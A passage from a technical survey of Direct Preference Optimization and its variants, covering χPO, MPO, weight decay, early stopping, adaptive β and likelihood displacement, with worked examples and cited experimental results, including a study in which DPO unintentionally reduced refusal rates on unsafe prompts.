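The extra term reduces the incentive to make a rare response much more common. At β = 0.1, a thousandfold increase in the probability of y_w adds about 100 to m, compared with 0.69 under DPO, so the logistic loss on the pair soon becomes negligible. But the term does not remove the incentive to push π(y_l) towards zero. As π(y_l) goes to zero, log z_l still goes to minus infinity and m to infinity, so the χ² term by itself does not give the logistic loss a finite minimiser on separable data.

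Clipping gives the published loss a finite minimiser. The loss limits each margin m to the range from −2R to 2R, so it is flat once every margin has reached 2R, which finite parameters can achieve. The same clip would give ordinary DPO a finite minimiser.

The theoretical guarantee needs both ingredients. With n comparisons, a finite class of N candidate policies and a suitable β, χPO's expected reward falls short of that of any chosen comparison policy π* by at most a constant times

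V·e^(2R)·√(C·log(N/δ)/n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here C is the average of π*/π_ref over the responses of π*, a measure of how well the data covers that policy, and V is an upper limit on the implicit reward gaps of every policy in the class. The χ² divergence is the reason that only the coverage of π* matters, rather than that of the worst policy in the class. But the theorem assumes that V is finite, which is exactly what separable data and an unrestricted network do not provide. Huang and colleagues suggest enforcing it, for instance by clipping. They also analyse a version with a separate reward model, which does not need V but assumes that the learned rewards are bounded.

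They tested χPO on TL;DR summaries with a Pythia model of 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o compared the outputs with reference summaries, and the win rates are averages over three seeds:

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

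χPO's advantage is small in the standard one-epoch setting and very large where DPO drifts furthest. χPO also stayed much closer to the reference model in KL divergence at the same β. Some of the gain may come from tuning, because the search for χPO covered two additional parameters at each β. It is also unclear how much clipping contributed. The listed settings include a clip on an exponent for numerical stability, but no value for R.

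The guarantee also requires that the reference model generated the responses in the preference data. Rashidinejad and Tian construct problems where training goes wrong when this condition fails. The problems have three responses, bounded parameters and a policy that stays close to the starting model, and one unlucky label on a rarely compared response misleads training. With probability of at least about 10%, DPO and IPO at any strength setting, and χPO with β up to 1/3, lose more than 0.15 in expected reward on a scale from 0 to 1. In a related construction, the starting model is already the best policy available, and training makes it worse. Distance from the reference model is a poor guide to uncertainty when the data came from elsewhere, as it often does.

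### Likelihood on the reference model's training data

Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, propose a penalty that needs neither fresh samples nor a reference model in memory. They point out that multiplying the probabilities of y_w and y_l by the same factor changes neither the DPO nor the IPO loss, so neither loss keeps the individual probabilities near their starting values. Their method, MPO, adds the average of −log π(y|x) over the data that produced the reference model. Up to a constant, this is a forward KL divergence from that data.

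The penalty does not directly affect a rejected response that is absent from the earlier data. MPO's preference term also sets no finite target for the margin, since it rewards a higher value of π(y_w)/(π(y_w) + π(y_l)) all the way to 1, so the margin still diverges when the scores are free.

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense text completion, or on a set of mathematics problems. They then trained it for one epoch on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The accuracies were:

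| Test | Before preference training | DPO | IPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84.1% | 80.1% | 81.7% | 86.1% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 64.8% | 58.9% | 58.5% | 67.1% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 17.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% | 16.0% |

MPO preserved the earlier skills while improving truthfulness scores about as much as DPO. But its penalty is further training on the earlier tasks, which DPO and IPO did not get. That extra training probably explains why two of MPO's scores rose above their starting values, since staying close to the starting model would not raise them. The experiment is therefore better evidence for rehearsing old data than for any particular limit on drift.

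### Weight decay

A penalty on the parameters avoids the problem of improbable responses. For a linear reward model, the ridge penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² keeps the minimiser finite, and λ sets the size of the margins. For a single pair whose difference vector has length 1, the gradient vanishes when the margin m satisfies σ(−m) = λm, so m grows roughly like log(1/λ) as λ shrinks.

The earlier example with an accuracy weight, a clarity weight and three training pairs shows what happens to the direction. Its max-margin direction lies at 63.4°, and the penalised minimiser moves towards it as λ shrinks:

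| λ | Weights | Angle | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1.71, 1.57) | 42.5° | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | (3.36, 4.59) | 53.8° | 2.29 |
| 0.0001 | (7.23, 12.05) | 59.0° | 6.03 |
| 0.000001 | (11.38, 20.23) | 60.6° | 10.1 |

As with gradient descent, the pairs with the smallest margins dominate the loss when the norm is large. Very weak decay therefore limits the scale of the rewards but leaves the ranking close to the one that unpenalised training approaches, and mislabelled support pairs keep their strong influence. Stronger decay also changes the ranking, because it gives more influence to pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

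For DPO, the corresponding penalty is on the parameters' distance from their starting values. Under the linear approximation, it keeps margins finite for responses of any length. Standard weight decay instead pulls the parameters towards zero, which would eventually erase what the language model learned before preference training. Neither penalty measures drift in the policy's outputs, since a small change in some parameters can alter the text more than a large change in others.

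### Costs

Weight decay adds almost no computation. A forward KL penalty requires samples from the reference model, which a developer can generate once before training because that model is frozen. A reverse KL penalty requires new samples from the policy as it changes, which removes much of DPO's simplicity.

Distillation adds at least one reward model, though each training response needs scoring only once. Fisch and colleagues trained policies for 10,000 steps on 32 chips and reward models for 3,000 steps on 16 chips, both at about the same steps per second. By that count, training one reward model adds about 15% to the computation for a single policy, and training five adds about 75%.

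Every added penalty also needs a coefficient that interacts with β. In the two-response example at β = 0.1, raising the forward KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the best margin from 29.4 nats to 2.65. Jiang and colleagues did not test different weights, and they warn that their penalty can overfit the earlier data. For χPO, the theoretically best β depends on the true rewards and on how well the data covers good policies. Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose it from the data.

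## The case for stopping early

The divergence theorems describe training that never ends, but preference training usually stops after a few passes through the data. Under plain gradient descent, the log-ratio margin also grows slowly late in training. In the one-pair solution, doubling the training time late in a run adds (1/β) log 2 to the margin. At β = 0.1, that is about 7 nats, and training for three epochs instead of one adds about 11. If this growth is the only harm, a developer can keep the loss unchanged and choose a good time to stop.

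### What a stopped run can guarantee

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) gives the best theoretical support for stopping early. Applied to preferences, its data model is a linear Bradley-Terry reward model with true weights w*. The difference vectors δ are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, and the label follows the true probability σ(w*·δ). Because the labels are noisy, no weights can rank all new pairs correctly. But Σ has rank at least n, so the n training pairs are separable.

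Wu and colleagues prove that when gradient descent starts from zero and stops at a suitable time, the expected logistic loss on new pairs approaches its minimum as n grows. The stopped model is then calibrated, meaning the average of (σ(w·δ) − σ(w*·δ))² goes to zero, and consistent, meaning its error rate approaches that of w*. This holds even in infinitely many dimensions, as long as Σ has a finite trace and the true reward gaps have finite variance.

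Without early stopping, the expected loss goes to infinity and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. Rescaling the rewards might reduce some of this error, but it cannot correct the ranking. When the rank of Σ is around n log n and the true rewards depend on few features, every weight vector that ranks all the training pairs correctly has an excess error rate of at least the order of 1/√(log n). Halving this bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand pairs to a trillion. With early stopping, polynomially many pairs are enough to reach a small excess error.

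The stopping time depends on w*. In the simplest version, training stops as soon as the training loss falls to the value that w* itself would have. The proof uses an inequality that holds for any fixed weight vector u and small enough steps, with L as the average loss:

‖w(t) − u‖²/(2ηt) + L(w(t)) ≤ L(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt).

As long as L(w(t)) is at least L(u), the distance ‖w(t) − u‖ is at most ‖u‖. Setting u = w* shows that the norm of w(t) is at most twice that of w* until training stops.

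Nobody knows w*, so Wu and colleagues present the theorem as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time, not as a usable algorithm. A developer can still estimate the training loss of w*, because it is the loss that correct probabilities would give. If two independent labellers disagree on 32% of pairs, that loss lies between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. A training loss well below that range means the model is fitting noise.

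The theory applies to DPO only through Sasaki and Sato's linear approximation, which is more accurate for a run that is stopped early than in the limit of infinite training.

If people's choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, the bound on the expected loss still holds relative to the best linear model, but the guarantees on calibration and error rate no longer hold. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) fills part of this gap for two Gaussian clusters with means μ and −μ and a random fraction of flipped labels. Training stops when the norm of w reaches four times that of the best weights, which are again unknown in practice.

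When the eigenvalues of the covariance fall fast enough, no method can improve on the resulting error rate by more than a constant factor. With eigenvalues proportional to 1/i², for example, the excess error falls as n^(−2/3), so halving it takes 2.8 times as much data. In around n log n dimensions, any linear classifier that fits every label has excess error at least on the order of 1/log n, and halving that bound requires squaring the number of examples. In a simulation with 972 examples, 3,888 dimensions and 10% of labels flipped, the excess error first fell and then rose as training approached a perfect fit.

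Bao shows that early in training, the alignment of w with the max-margin direction improves like log log t, and proves a matching lower bound. If the max-margin direction is worth reaching, this slow improvement favours stopping early, because further training mostly increases the norm of w. The proof's time bounds are too large to help plan a run. For a smallest margin of 0.1 and an average margin of 0.5, the bound on the time to raise the cosine from 0 to 0.1 has a logarithm above e^2,000. With noisy labels, the max-margin direction may also give a poor ranking, in which case training should stop before w gets close to it.

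### Stopping time as a penalty

Stopping at time t resembles adding the ridge penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² with λ = 1/(ηt). Let u be the minimiser of the penalised loss. Wu and colleagues combine the inequality above with the fact that no other weights have a lower penalised loss, and obtain

‖w(t) − u‖ ≤ ‖w(t)‖/√2.

The two solutions are therefore at most 45° apart, and the norm of w(t) is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of u. In the earlier example with scores for accuracy and clarity, they are much closer than that:

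| t | λ | Angle, stopped | Angle, ridge | Norm, stopped | Norm, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 38.0° | 42.5° | 3.06 | 2.32 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 53.7° | 53.8° | 7.77 | 5.69 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 60.9° | 60.6° | 28.4 | 23.2 |

For least squares, the link extends to performance. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) cites a proof that stopped gradient descent with infinitesimal steps has at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge regression. So for a linear model, choosing a stopping time is much like choosing λ, at least under plain gradient descent, since Adam follows a different path.

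### One stopping point for many pairs

Different pairs need different margins, and they reach them at different times. The one-pair solution at β = 0.1 gives:

| Preference rate | Correct reward margin | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 439 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 10,260 |

If training stops at t = 439, every isolated pair has a margin of 1.39, whatever its true preference rate. IPO and uniform label smoothing have the same weakness. For a pair with a true rate of 0.8, though, the exact stopping time matters little. Stopping at half or twice the ideal time gives a predicted probability of 0.70 or 0.89, and raises the expected loss only from 0.50 to 0.53.

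The model also learns some pairs faster than others because their gradients differ in size. Suppose it learns one pair ten times as fast as another. When the slower pair reaches a margin of 1.39, the faster one is at 3.72, a predicted probability of 0.976. Stopping when the faster pair reaches 1.39 leaves the slower one at 0.21.

A single stopping point works much better when pairs share features. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs with 10% of labels flipped, each pair has one shared and one private feature. With infinitesimal steps on the summed loss, the shared weight comes within 0.03 of its correct value, log 9, by t = 0.05. The model starts to rank flipped pairs according to their wrong labels only at about t = 3.7, which takes about 70 times as long. If training stops anywhere between these two times, the predicted probability on new pairs is between 0.89 and 0.93, and the correct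 value is 0.90. Early stopping works here because the true preference lies in a strong shared direction and the noise lies in weak private ones.

Fisch and colleagues raise an objection specific to language models. They analyse DPO on a policy that treats a response as a bag of words, with one score per token. When y_w and y_l are nearly identical, training moves probability from y_w to strings that just repeat the tokens that distinguish y_w from y_l. They conclude that early stopping must trade off degeneration on such pairs against underfitting on pairs with more distinct responses.

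Their proof shows only that an upper bound on the probability of y_w falls steadily, so the probability itself may rise at first. For example, if two 100-token responses differ in one token, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the starting policy is uniform, the probability of y_w rises until Δ is about 12 nats (a reward margin of 1.2 at β = 0.1), then falls. If the responses have no tokens in common and no token repeats, it rises throughout. The first case supports the objection, but even there training could stop before the probability starts to fall.

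### Which signal to stop on

For a reward model, the theory suggests using the held-out logistic loss to decide when to stop training, because it directly estimates the quantity Wu and colleagues bound. But choosing the reward model with the lowest validation loss did not protect Zhu and colleagues' policy. Possibly that model was still wrong about the responses the policy moved towards.

Held-out loss is an even weaker guide for DPO, because it measures the policy on given responses, not on the responses it generates. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained models on UltraFeedback with β = 0.1 and evaluated them after every epoch. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss did not have the best win rate, and higher losses were associated with better win rates. They used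 one random seed and one checkpoint per epoch, so the result does not show how well a finer search over checkpoints would do.

Timings reported by Barla and colleagues suggest that developers can monitor win rates during training, although Barla and colleagues argue that they cannot and that early stopping is therefore not an option. One epoch on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 3.6 hours, and generating and judging responses to 805 prompts took about half an hour, so a check after every epoch would add roughly 14% to training time. Barla and colleagues also report the win rates of competing methods at each method's best epoch, which is early stopping on judged quality. A developer who does this needs separate prompts for the final evaluation, and the judge's biases would still affect the results.

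*Don't stop me now* (2026) argues that, for neural networks in general, the training loss may not align with the metric that matters, so the choice of validation criterion determines which checkpoint is kept.

The share of responses that end mid-sentence is an easier warning sign to measure. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares models at training budgets of $300, $400 and $1,000. For a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the win rate on helpfulness fell from 0.876 to 0.794 at the largest budget, while the share of truncated responses rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The paper recommends a full evaluation when this share rises sharply, but cautions that a flat share does not prove that further training is safe.

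KL divergence could also be used to decide when to stop. In Tang and colleagues' summarisation runs, the win rate peaked at similar divergences under every loss, so a KL limit might carry over between methods on the same task. Someone would first have to find the peak by judging outputs.

The training loss alone is a poor guide to when to stop. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes a rule that stops reward training when the loss has changed by less than 10% three times in a row. On separable data, the late loss under gradient descent falls as 1/t, so the change per step drops below 10% after about ten steps, regardless of the margins. With a small learning rate, the change may be below 10% from the start.

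### Epochs and learning rates in published recipes

Developers of open models rely on benchmarks to choose checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes limiting supervised fine-tuning on example responses to two epochs before DPO to avoid overfitting. The developers tried several learning rates and used their evaluation suite to choose candidate checkpoints.

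Not all research runs on preference data are short. Fisch and colleagues made about five passes through their training pairs at a learning rate of 10^(−6) and used a validation set to select policies. Barla and colleagues used a learning rate of 10^(−5), but trained only small added matrices (low-rank adapters) instead of the full network.

How many epochs is too many depends on β and the learning rate. In Huang and colleagues' DPO runs at β = 0.05, the win rate fell between the first epoch and the fourth, which supports stopping early, but at β = 0.005 even one epoch was too long. The learning rate matters as much as β. Under Adam, 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 10^(−6) can move each parameter by only about 0.01, and a tenfold higher rate allows the same movement in a tenth of the steps. Decaying the learning rate to zero also stops training gradually.

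Poor results after DPO can also have causes that stopping early would only hide. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. Its developers ran DPO at a much lower learning rate than supervised fine-tuning. The first version converged but scored below the starting checkpoint on benchmarks, although the same recipe caused no drop in a conventional model. They then turned off two mechanisms for balancing load between subnetworks, which they had set up for higher learning rates. After that change, DPO improved helpfulness and preserved reasoning.

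### Changing β during training

Some methods adjust β as training proceeds, which could in principle slow a policy that has moved far enough. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, use a feedback rule. After each step k they multiply β by

exp(−κ(βΔ_k − z)),

where Δ_k is the average log-ratio margin in the batch, z is a target reward margin and κ sets the speed of adjustment. The rule is at rest when β = z/Δ_k, and near that point it is stable if κz is between 0 and 2.

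The rule holds βΔ near its target but does not limit Δ. As Δ grows, β falls, which keeps the gradient from vanishing. If β follows z/Δ exactly, the one-pair equation becomes

Δ' = zσ(−z)/Δ,

so Δ grows like √t instead of log t.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe another approach, TR-DPO, which periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. Each replacement resets the margin to zero and restores the full gradient. The table compares both methods with ordinary DPO for a single pair, measuring Δ from the original reference model:

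| t | Fixed β = 0.1 | β lowered to hold βΔ at 1 | Reference replaced every 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 37 |
| 10,000 | 45.7 | 73.0 | 368 |
| 100,000 | 69.0 | 232 | 3,680 |

Lee and colleagues' own method, ε-DPO, sets β separately for each pair. It uses the outputs of the current policy and the reference model to estimate how log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) would change if β were slightly lower or higher. It lowers β for a pair if the ratio would rise steadily as β falls, and raises β if the ratio would rise with it. The average β over the batch becomes the new baseline. Under plain gradient descent, lowering β increases the gradient on a pair whose reward margin is above 1.28 and reduces it on a pair below that. The method can therefore speed up learning on the pairs whose margins have already moved furthest.

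Faster drift did not hurt performance in Qu and colleagues' experiments. On AlpacaEval 2, their rule raised the length-controlled win rate from 19.2% to 22.7% for Llama-3-8B and from 17.2% to 22.1% for Qwen3-8B. Three preset schedules for β reached only 19.1% to 20.3% on the Llama model. IPO, which has a finite target margin, reached 8.6%. The β for ordinary DPO may simply have been too large in these runs, or training may have stopped too soon.

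A rule for slowing a policy down would have to raise β late in training. Under plain gradient descent, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 at Δ = 50 makes the push on the margin 74 times weaker. Adam would undo much of that reduction if the push weakened equally on every pair, so with Adam the learning rate has to fall as well.

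## The case that falling response probabilities matter more than growing margins

Changing the loss, the labels or the stopping time changes how far apart training pushes y_w and y_l. A rival view is that we should watch the probabilities of the two responses instead of this gap, or margin. The DPO loss depends on the responses only through the ratio of their probabilities, so the loss can fall while both responses become less likely. The probability they lose goes to other text, and the harm depends on what that text is, which the margin doesn't show.

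### What the DPO loss leaves open

Fisch and colleagues identify every policy that minimises the DPO loss when no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own free parameter. Such a policy gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response more than zero. It may put nearly all of its probability on text that is not in the training data.

Suppose the reference model gives y_w and y_l a probability of 0.2 each. One policy raises y_w to 0.9, and another lowers it to one in a million and so produces other text almost every time. If y_w is e^50 times as likely as y_l under both policies, then Δ is 50 for both. At β = 0.1, both have a loss of 0.0067.

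The result does not show that gradient descent reaches the bad policies. If a prompt has one preference pair and each response has its own freely adjustable score, every gradient step raises the score of y_w, lowers that of y_l and leaves the others unchanged. The log-probability of y_w then rises at a rate proportional to 1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l), which is positive. y_w can become less likely only if responses share parameters, as they do in any language model.

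### A bag-of-words policy

In Fisch and colleagues' bag-of-words policy, all responses share one score θ_i per token. If c(y) is the vector of token counts in a response of length n, then

log π(y) = c(y)·θ − n log Σ_i e^(θ_i).

Starting from θ = 0, gradient descent on one pair gives θ = sD, where D = c(y_w) − c(y_l) and s grows during training.

Take "the film was good" as the preferred response, "the film was bad" as the rejected one, and a vocabulary of just these five words. D is +1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for the rest, so Δ = 2s. Training raises the score of "good" at every position, not only the last. The probabilities of three strings are:

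| Δ | "the film was good" | "the film was bad" | "good good good good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 1.27 | 0.0022 | 0.0006 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.000002 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.0000003 | 10^(−11) | 0.92 |

The preferred response gains probability until Δ reaches 1.27 and then loses it. In general, if ŷ repeats the token with the largest entry in D, then

log π(y_w) − log π(ŷ) = s(c(y_w)·D − n·max D),

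which is never positive. In the example it equals −3s.

The collapse can happen even when the margin is small. At β = 0.1, Δ = 10 is a reward margin of only 1. IPO's target at τ = 0.1 is 5 nats, and the preferred response has already lost 86% of its initial probability by the time training reaches that target.

The preferred response loses probability from the first step when c(y_w)·c(y_l) is greater than ‖c(y_w)‖². For example, if "very very good film" is preferred to "very very very good", these values are 7 and 6. Training raises the score of "film" and lowers the score of "very". Because the preferred response uses "very" twice, it loses more from "very" than it gains from "film".

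The example exaggerates the effect, because a real language model can learn to write "good" after "was" without writing it everywhere. But the condition under which a response's probability falls immediately has a close counterpart in real models.

### When the preferred response loses probability

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the training loss also falls. For a single pair, let v_w and v_l be the gradients of log π(y_w) and log π(y_l), and let k = βσ(−βΔ). Gradient descent moves the parameters along k(v_w − v_l), so

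- Δ grows at the rate k‖v_w − v_l‖²,
- log π(y_w) changes at the rate k(‖v_w‖² − v_w·v_l).

The margin grows whenever the two gradients differ. The preferred response loses probability when v_w·v_l is greater than ‖v_w‖², which requires the gradients to point in similar directions and v_l to be longer. The loss function affects only the positive factor k, which sets the speed of these changes but not their sign.

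Razin and colleagues look at the last stage of the network to find out which responses meet this condition. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of that token's vector and a hidden state, which summarises the text so far. If the token vectors and hidden states are treated as free parameters, as they are in this analysis, displacement for one-token responses is stronger when the vectors of the two responses are similar, and when other likely tokens have vectors that align with the difference between those two vectors.

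A two-dimensional example with invented vectors shows how this can favour the opposite of the preferred answer. Let "No" be (−1, 1), "Never" (−2, 0) and "Yes" (1, 1), and suppose that "No" is preferred to "Never". Training moves the hidden state along "No" minus "Never", which is (1, 1). That raises the score of "Yes", lowers the score of "Never" and leaves the score of "No" unchanged. If the hidden state starts at (−1, 4) and the token vectors are fixed, the probabilities are:

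| Δ | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.00002 | 0.95 |

Razin and colleagues observed the same pattern in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model for one epoch on the preferred one-word answers, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts:

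| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

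Some of these drops in probability are harmless. When "Yes" was preferred to "No", the tokens that gained notable probability were variants of "Yes" with different capitalization or a leading space. When the two answers had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning also gained probability. The results were similar without the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO in place of DPO.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the hidden states. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of y_w and y_l. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

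H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖²,

the bag-of-words condition with hidden states in place of word counts. The derivation sets a coefficient on each product of hidden states to 1, which is a simplification, although these coefficients were mostly positive in the models they checked.

The score nevertheless predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues trained models on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at five levels of the score. The probability of the preferred responses fell further on higher-scoring subsets and rose on the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance between the responses did not predict displacement. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, because the hidden states of different responses almost always have positive inner products and a longer response adds more of these positive terms to H_w·H_l.

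### Refusals that turn into compliance

The most serious case in *Unintentional Unalignment* concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues used the model they were about to train to generate two responses to each unsafe prompt. They labelled refusals as better than compliance, and if both responses were refusals or both complied, a reward model chose between them. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals.

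DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The models became less safe on these prompts even though they had learned to rank refusals higher for them. The refusal rate fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop in refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when more pairs were kept. Smaller datasets also mean less training in total, but the number of pairs does not by itself explain the result. Pairs with two refusals and pairs with two compliant answers each lowered the refusal rate when Razin and colleagues trained on them separately.

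Despite such failures, a fall in π(y_w) is not always harmful. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is frequently benign there. The RLHF objective can even require a fall. Its optimal policy multiplies the probability of a response by exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), so y_w should become less likely whenever its reward is below β log Z(x). Suppose that three equally likely responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1. If the training pair contains only the last two, the preferred response should fall from 0.33 to 0.24, because a better response exists. The harm from a fall depends on which responses gain probability, so the log-probability of y_w alone is not enough to judge it.

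### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer another explanation, which starts from the downward push on the rejected response. Consider one next-token distribution with probabilities π_j and a small gradient step of size s that lowers the rejected token l. The score of every other token j rises by sπ_j, so likely tokens gain most. After normalisation, the log-probability of token j changes by

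s(π_j + π_l − Σ_i π_i²).

Token j therefore becomes more likely only if π_j exceeds Σ_i π_i² − π_l. Two examples with four tokens show why the probability of the rejected token matters:

| Rejected token | Other tokens | Threshold | Tokens that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.43 | only the first |
| 0.30 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.06 | all three |

Pushing down the probability of an unlikely token concentrates probability on the token that is already most likely and lowers the probability of every other token. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

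The researchers tested the account on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, each trained on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, the preferred and rejected responses lost probability, and so did rephrasings of both. To find where the probability went, the researchers recorded the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred response, given the preceding words. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, which shows that the predictions became sharper. This is weaker evidence about what the model writes when it generates freely, because each prediction followed the words of the preferred response.

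Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot fully explain displacement. When two one-token responses follow the same prompt, DPO pushes the preferred token up as well as the rejected token down, and the two pushes cancel on every other token. They prove that the preferred token then never loses probability if the hidden state stays fixed. Displacement in their one-token experiments must therefore involve changes in the hidden state.

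The objection has less force for long responses. Once y_w and y_l diverge, their next tokens follow different text, so the upward push no longer directly cancels the downward push. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that squeezing is more complicated here, where the relative strength of the two pushes also depends on how the network relates the two texts. Both mechanisms can operate in the same training run.

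### First steps and late training

These effects depend on separable data to different degrees. The degenerate optima require it, because a single vote for y_l over y_w would make the loss infinite as π(y_l) goes to zero. Even with such a vote, the loss would determine only the ratio of the two probabilities, so both could still be small.

Likelihood displacement can occur without separable data. Whether log π(y_w) rises or falls depends on the gradients at the current parameters, and it can fall at the first step, when Δ is still zero. A single downward step on an unlikely token is also enough to cause squeezing. Separable data makes these effects last longer, because the push k stays positive at every finite margin.

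*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that squeezing gets stronger late in DPO training because the rejected responses have become very unlikely by then. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, traces the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already ranks low. The DPO loss on such pairs is small, but the paper argues that the gradient on the rejected response is often still large enough to destabilise training.

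Sasaki and Sato report log-probabilities from a run long enough to compare early and late training. They trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs:

| Epoch | log π(y_w) | log π(y_l) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 0.79 nats for every nat the margin grew between epochs 1 and 100, and by 0.37 nats per nat between epochs 100 and 1,000. Although the rate slowed, 45% of the total fall came after epoch 100. A shorter run would have avoided much of the damage, but displacement had already begun by then. The model is small and had ample opportunity to memorise its 100 pairs, so these proportions may not carry over to larger runs.

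### DPO-Positive and added supervised terms

The usual repairs hold up the preferred response directly. One adds a supervised term, −λ log π(y_w), to the DPO loss. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead subtracts a penalty inside the logistic function when y_w has become less likely than under the reference model:

−log σ(β(Δ − λ·max(0, log π_ref(y_w) − log π(y_w)))).

Under unmodified DPO, the preferred response loses probability when v_w·v_l is greater than ‖v_w‖². Adding the supervised term raises this threshold to (1 + λ/k)‖v_w‖². DPO-Positive raises it to (1 + λ)‖v_w‖² once y_w is below its starting probability. In the "very very good film" example, with a vocabulary of those three words, v_w·v_l is 2.5 times ‖v_w‖² at the start, so DPO-Positive needs a λ above 1.5 to halt the initial fall.

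The supervised term becomes stronger relative to the preference term as training proceeds. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the ratio of their weights, λ/k, rises from 1 at the start to 75 at a reward margin of 5. Training on a pair with that margin is mostly supervised fine-tuning on y_w. In DPO-Positive, the two parts weaken together, so their balance does not change.

Neither repair creates a finite minimiser when each response has its own score. DPO-Positive changes the path of training but has the same set of optimal policies as DPO. As π(y_l) goes to zero, Δ goes to infinity, and a finite shortfall in π(y_w) cannot offset that growth.

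The supervised term excludes the degenerate policies. If the total loss is below its starting value, the log-probability of the preferred responses cannot have fallen by more than 0.693/λ on average, or 6.9 nats for λ = 0.1. But for a prompt with one pair, both terms of the loss keep falling as π(y_w) approaches 1, and that limit is far from the reference model. If y_w has probability e^(−300) under the reference model, the reverse KL divergence at the limit is 300 nats.

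A finite optimum also requires a limit on how far the probability of y_l can fall. Fisch and colleagues' pessimistic penalty provides one when they estimate it on the training responses. Combining IPO's squared loss with a one-sided penalty on falls in π(y_w) would also give a finite minimiser, because the policy can keep y_w at its starting probability and lower that of y_l until Δ reaches the target.

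In the refusal experiment, an added supervised term prevented the drop in refusal rates. Filtering the data by CHES score raised them further, so Razin and colleagues favour better data over a modified loss. There is also some reason to keep at least part of the downward push on rejected responses. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's upward and downward pushes and suggests that the downward one may contribute to DPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar inputs.

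### Choosing the responses

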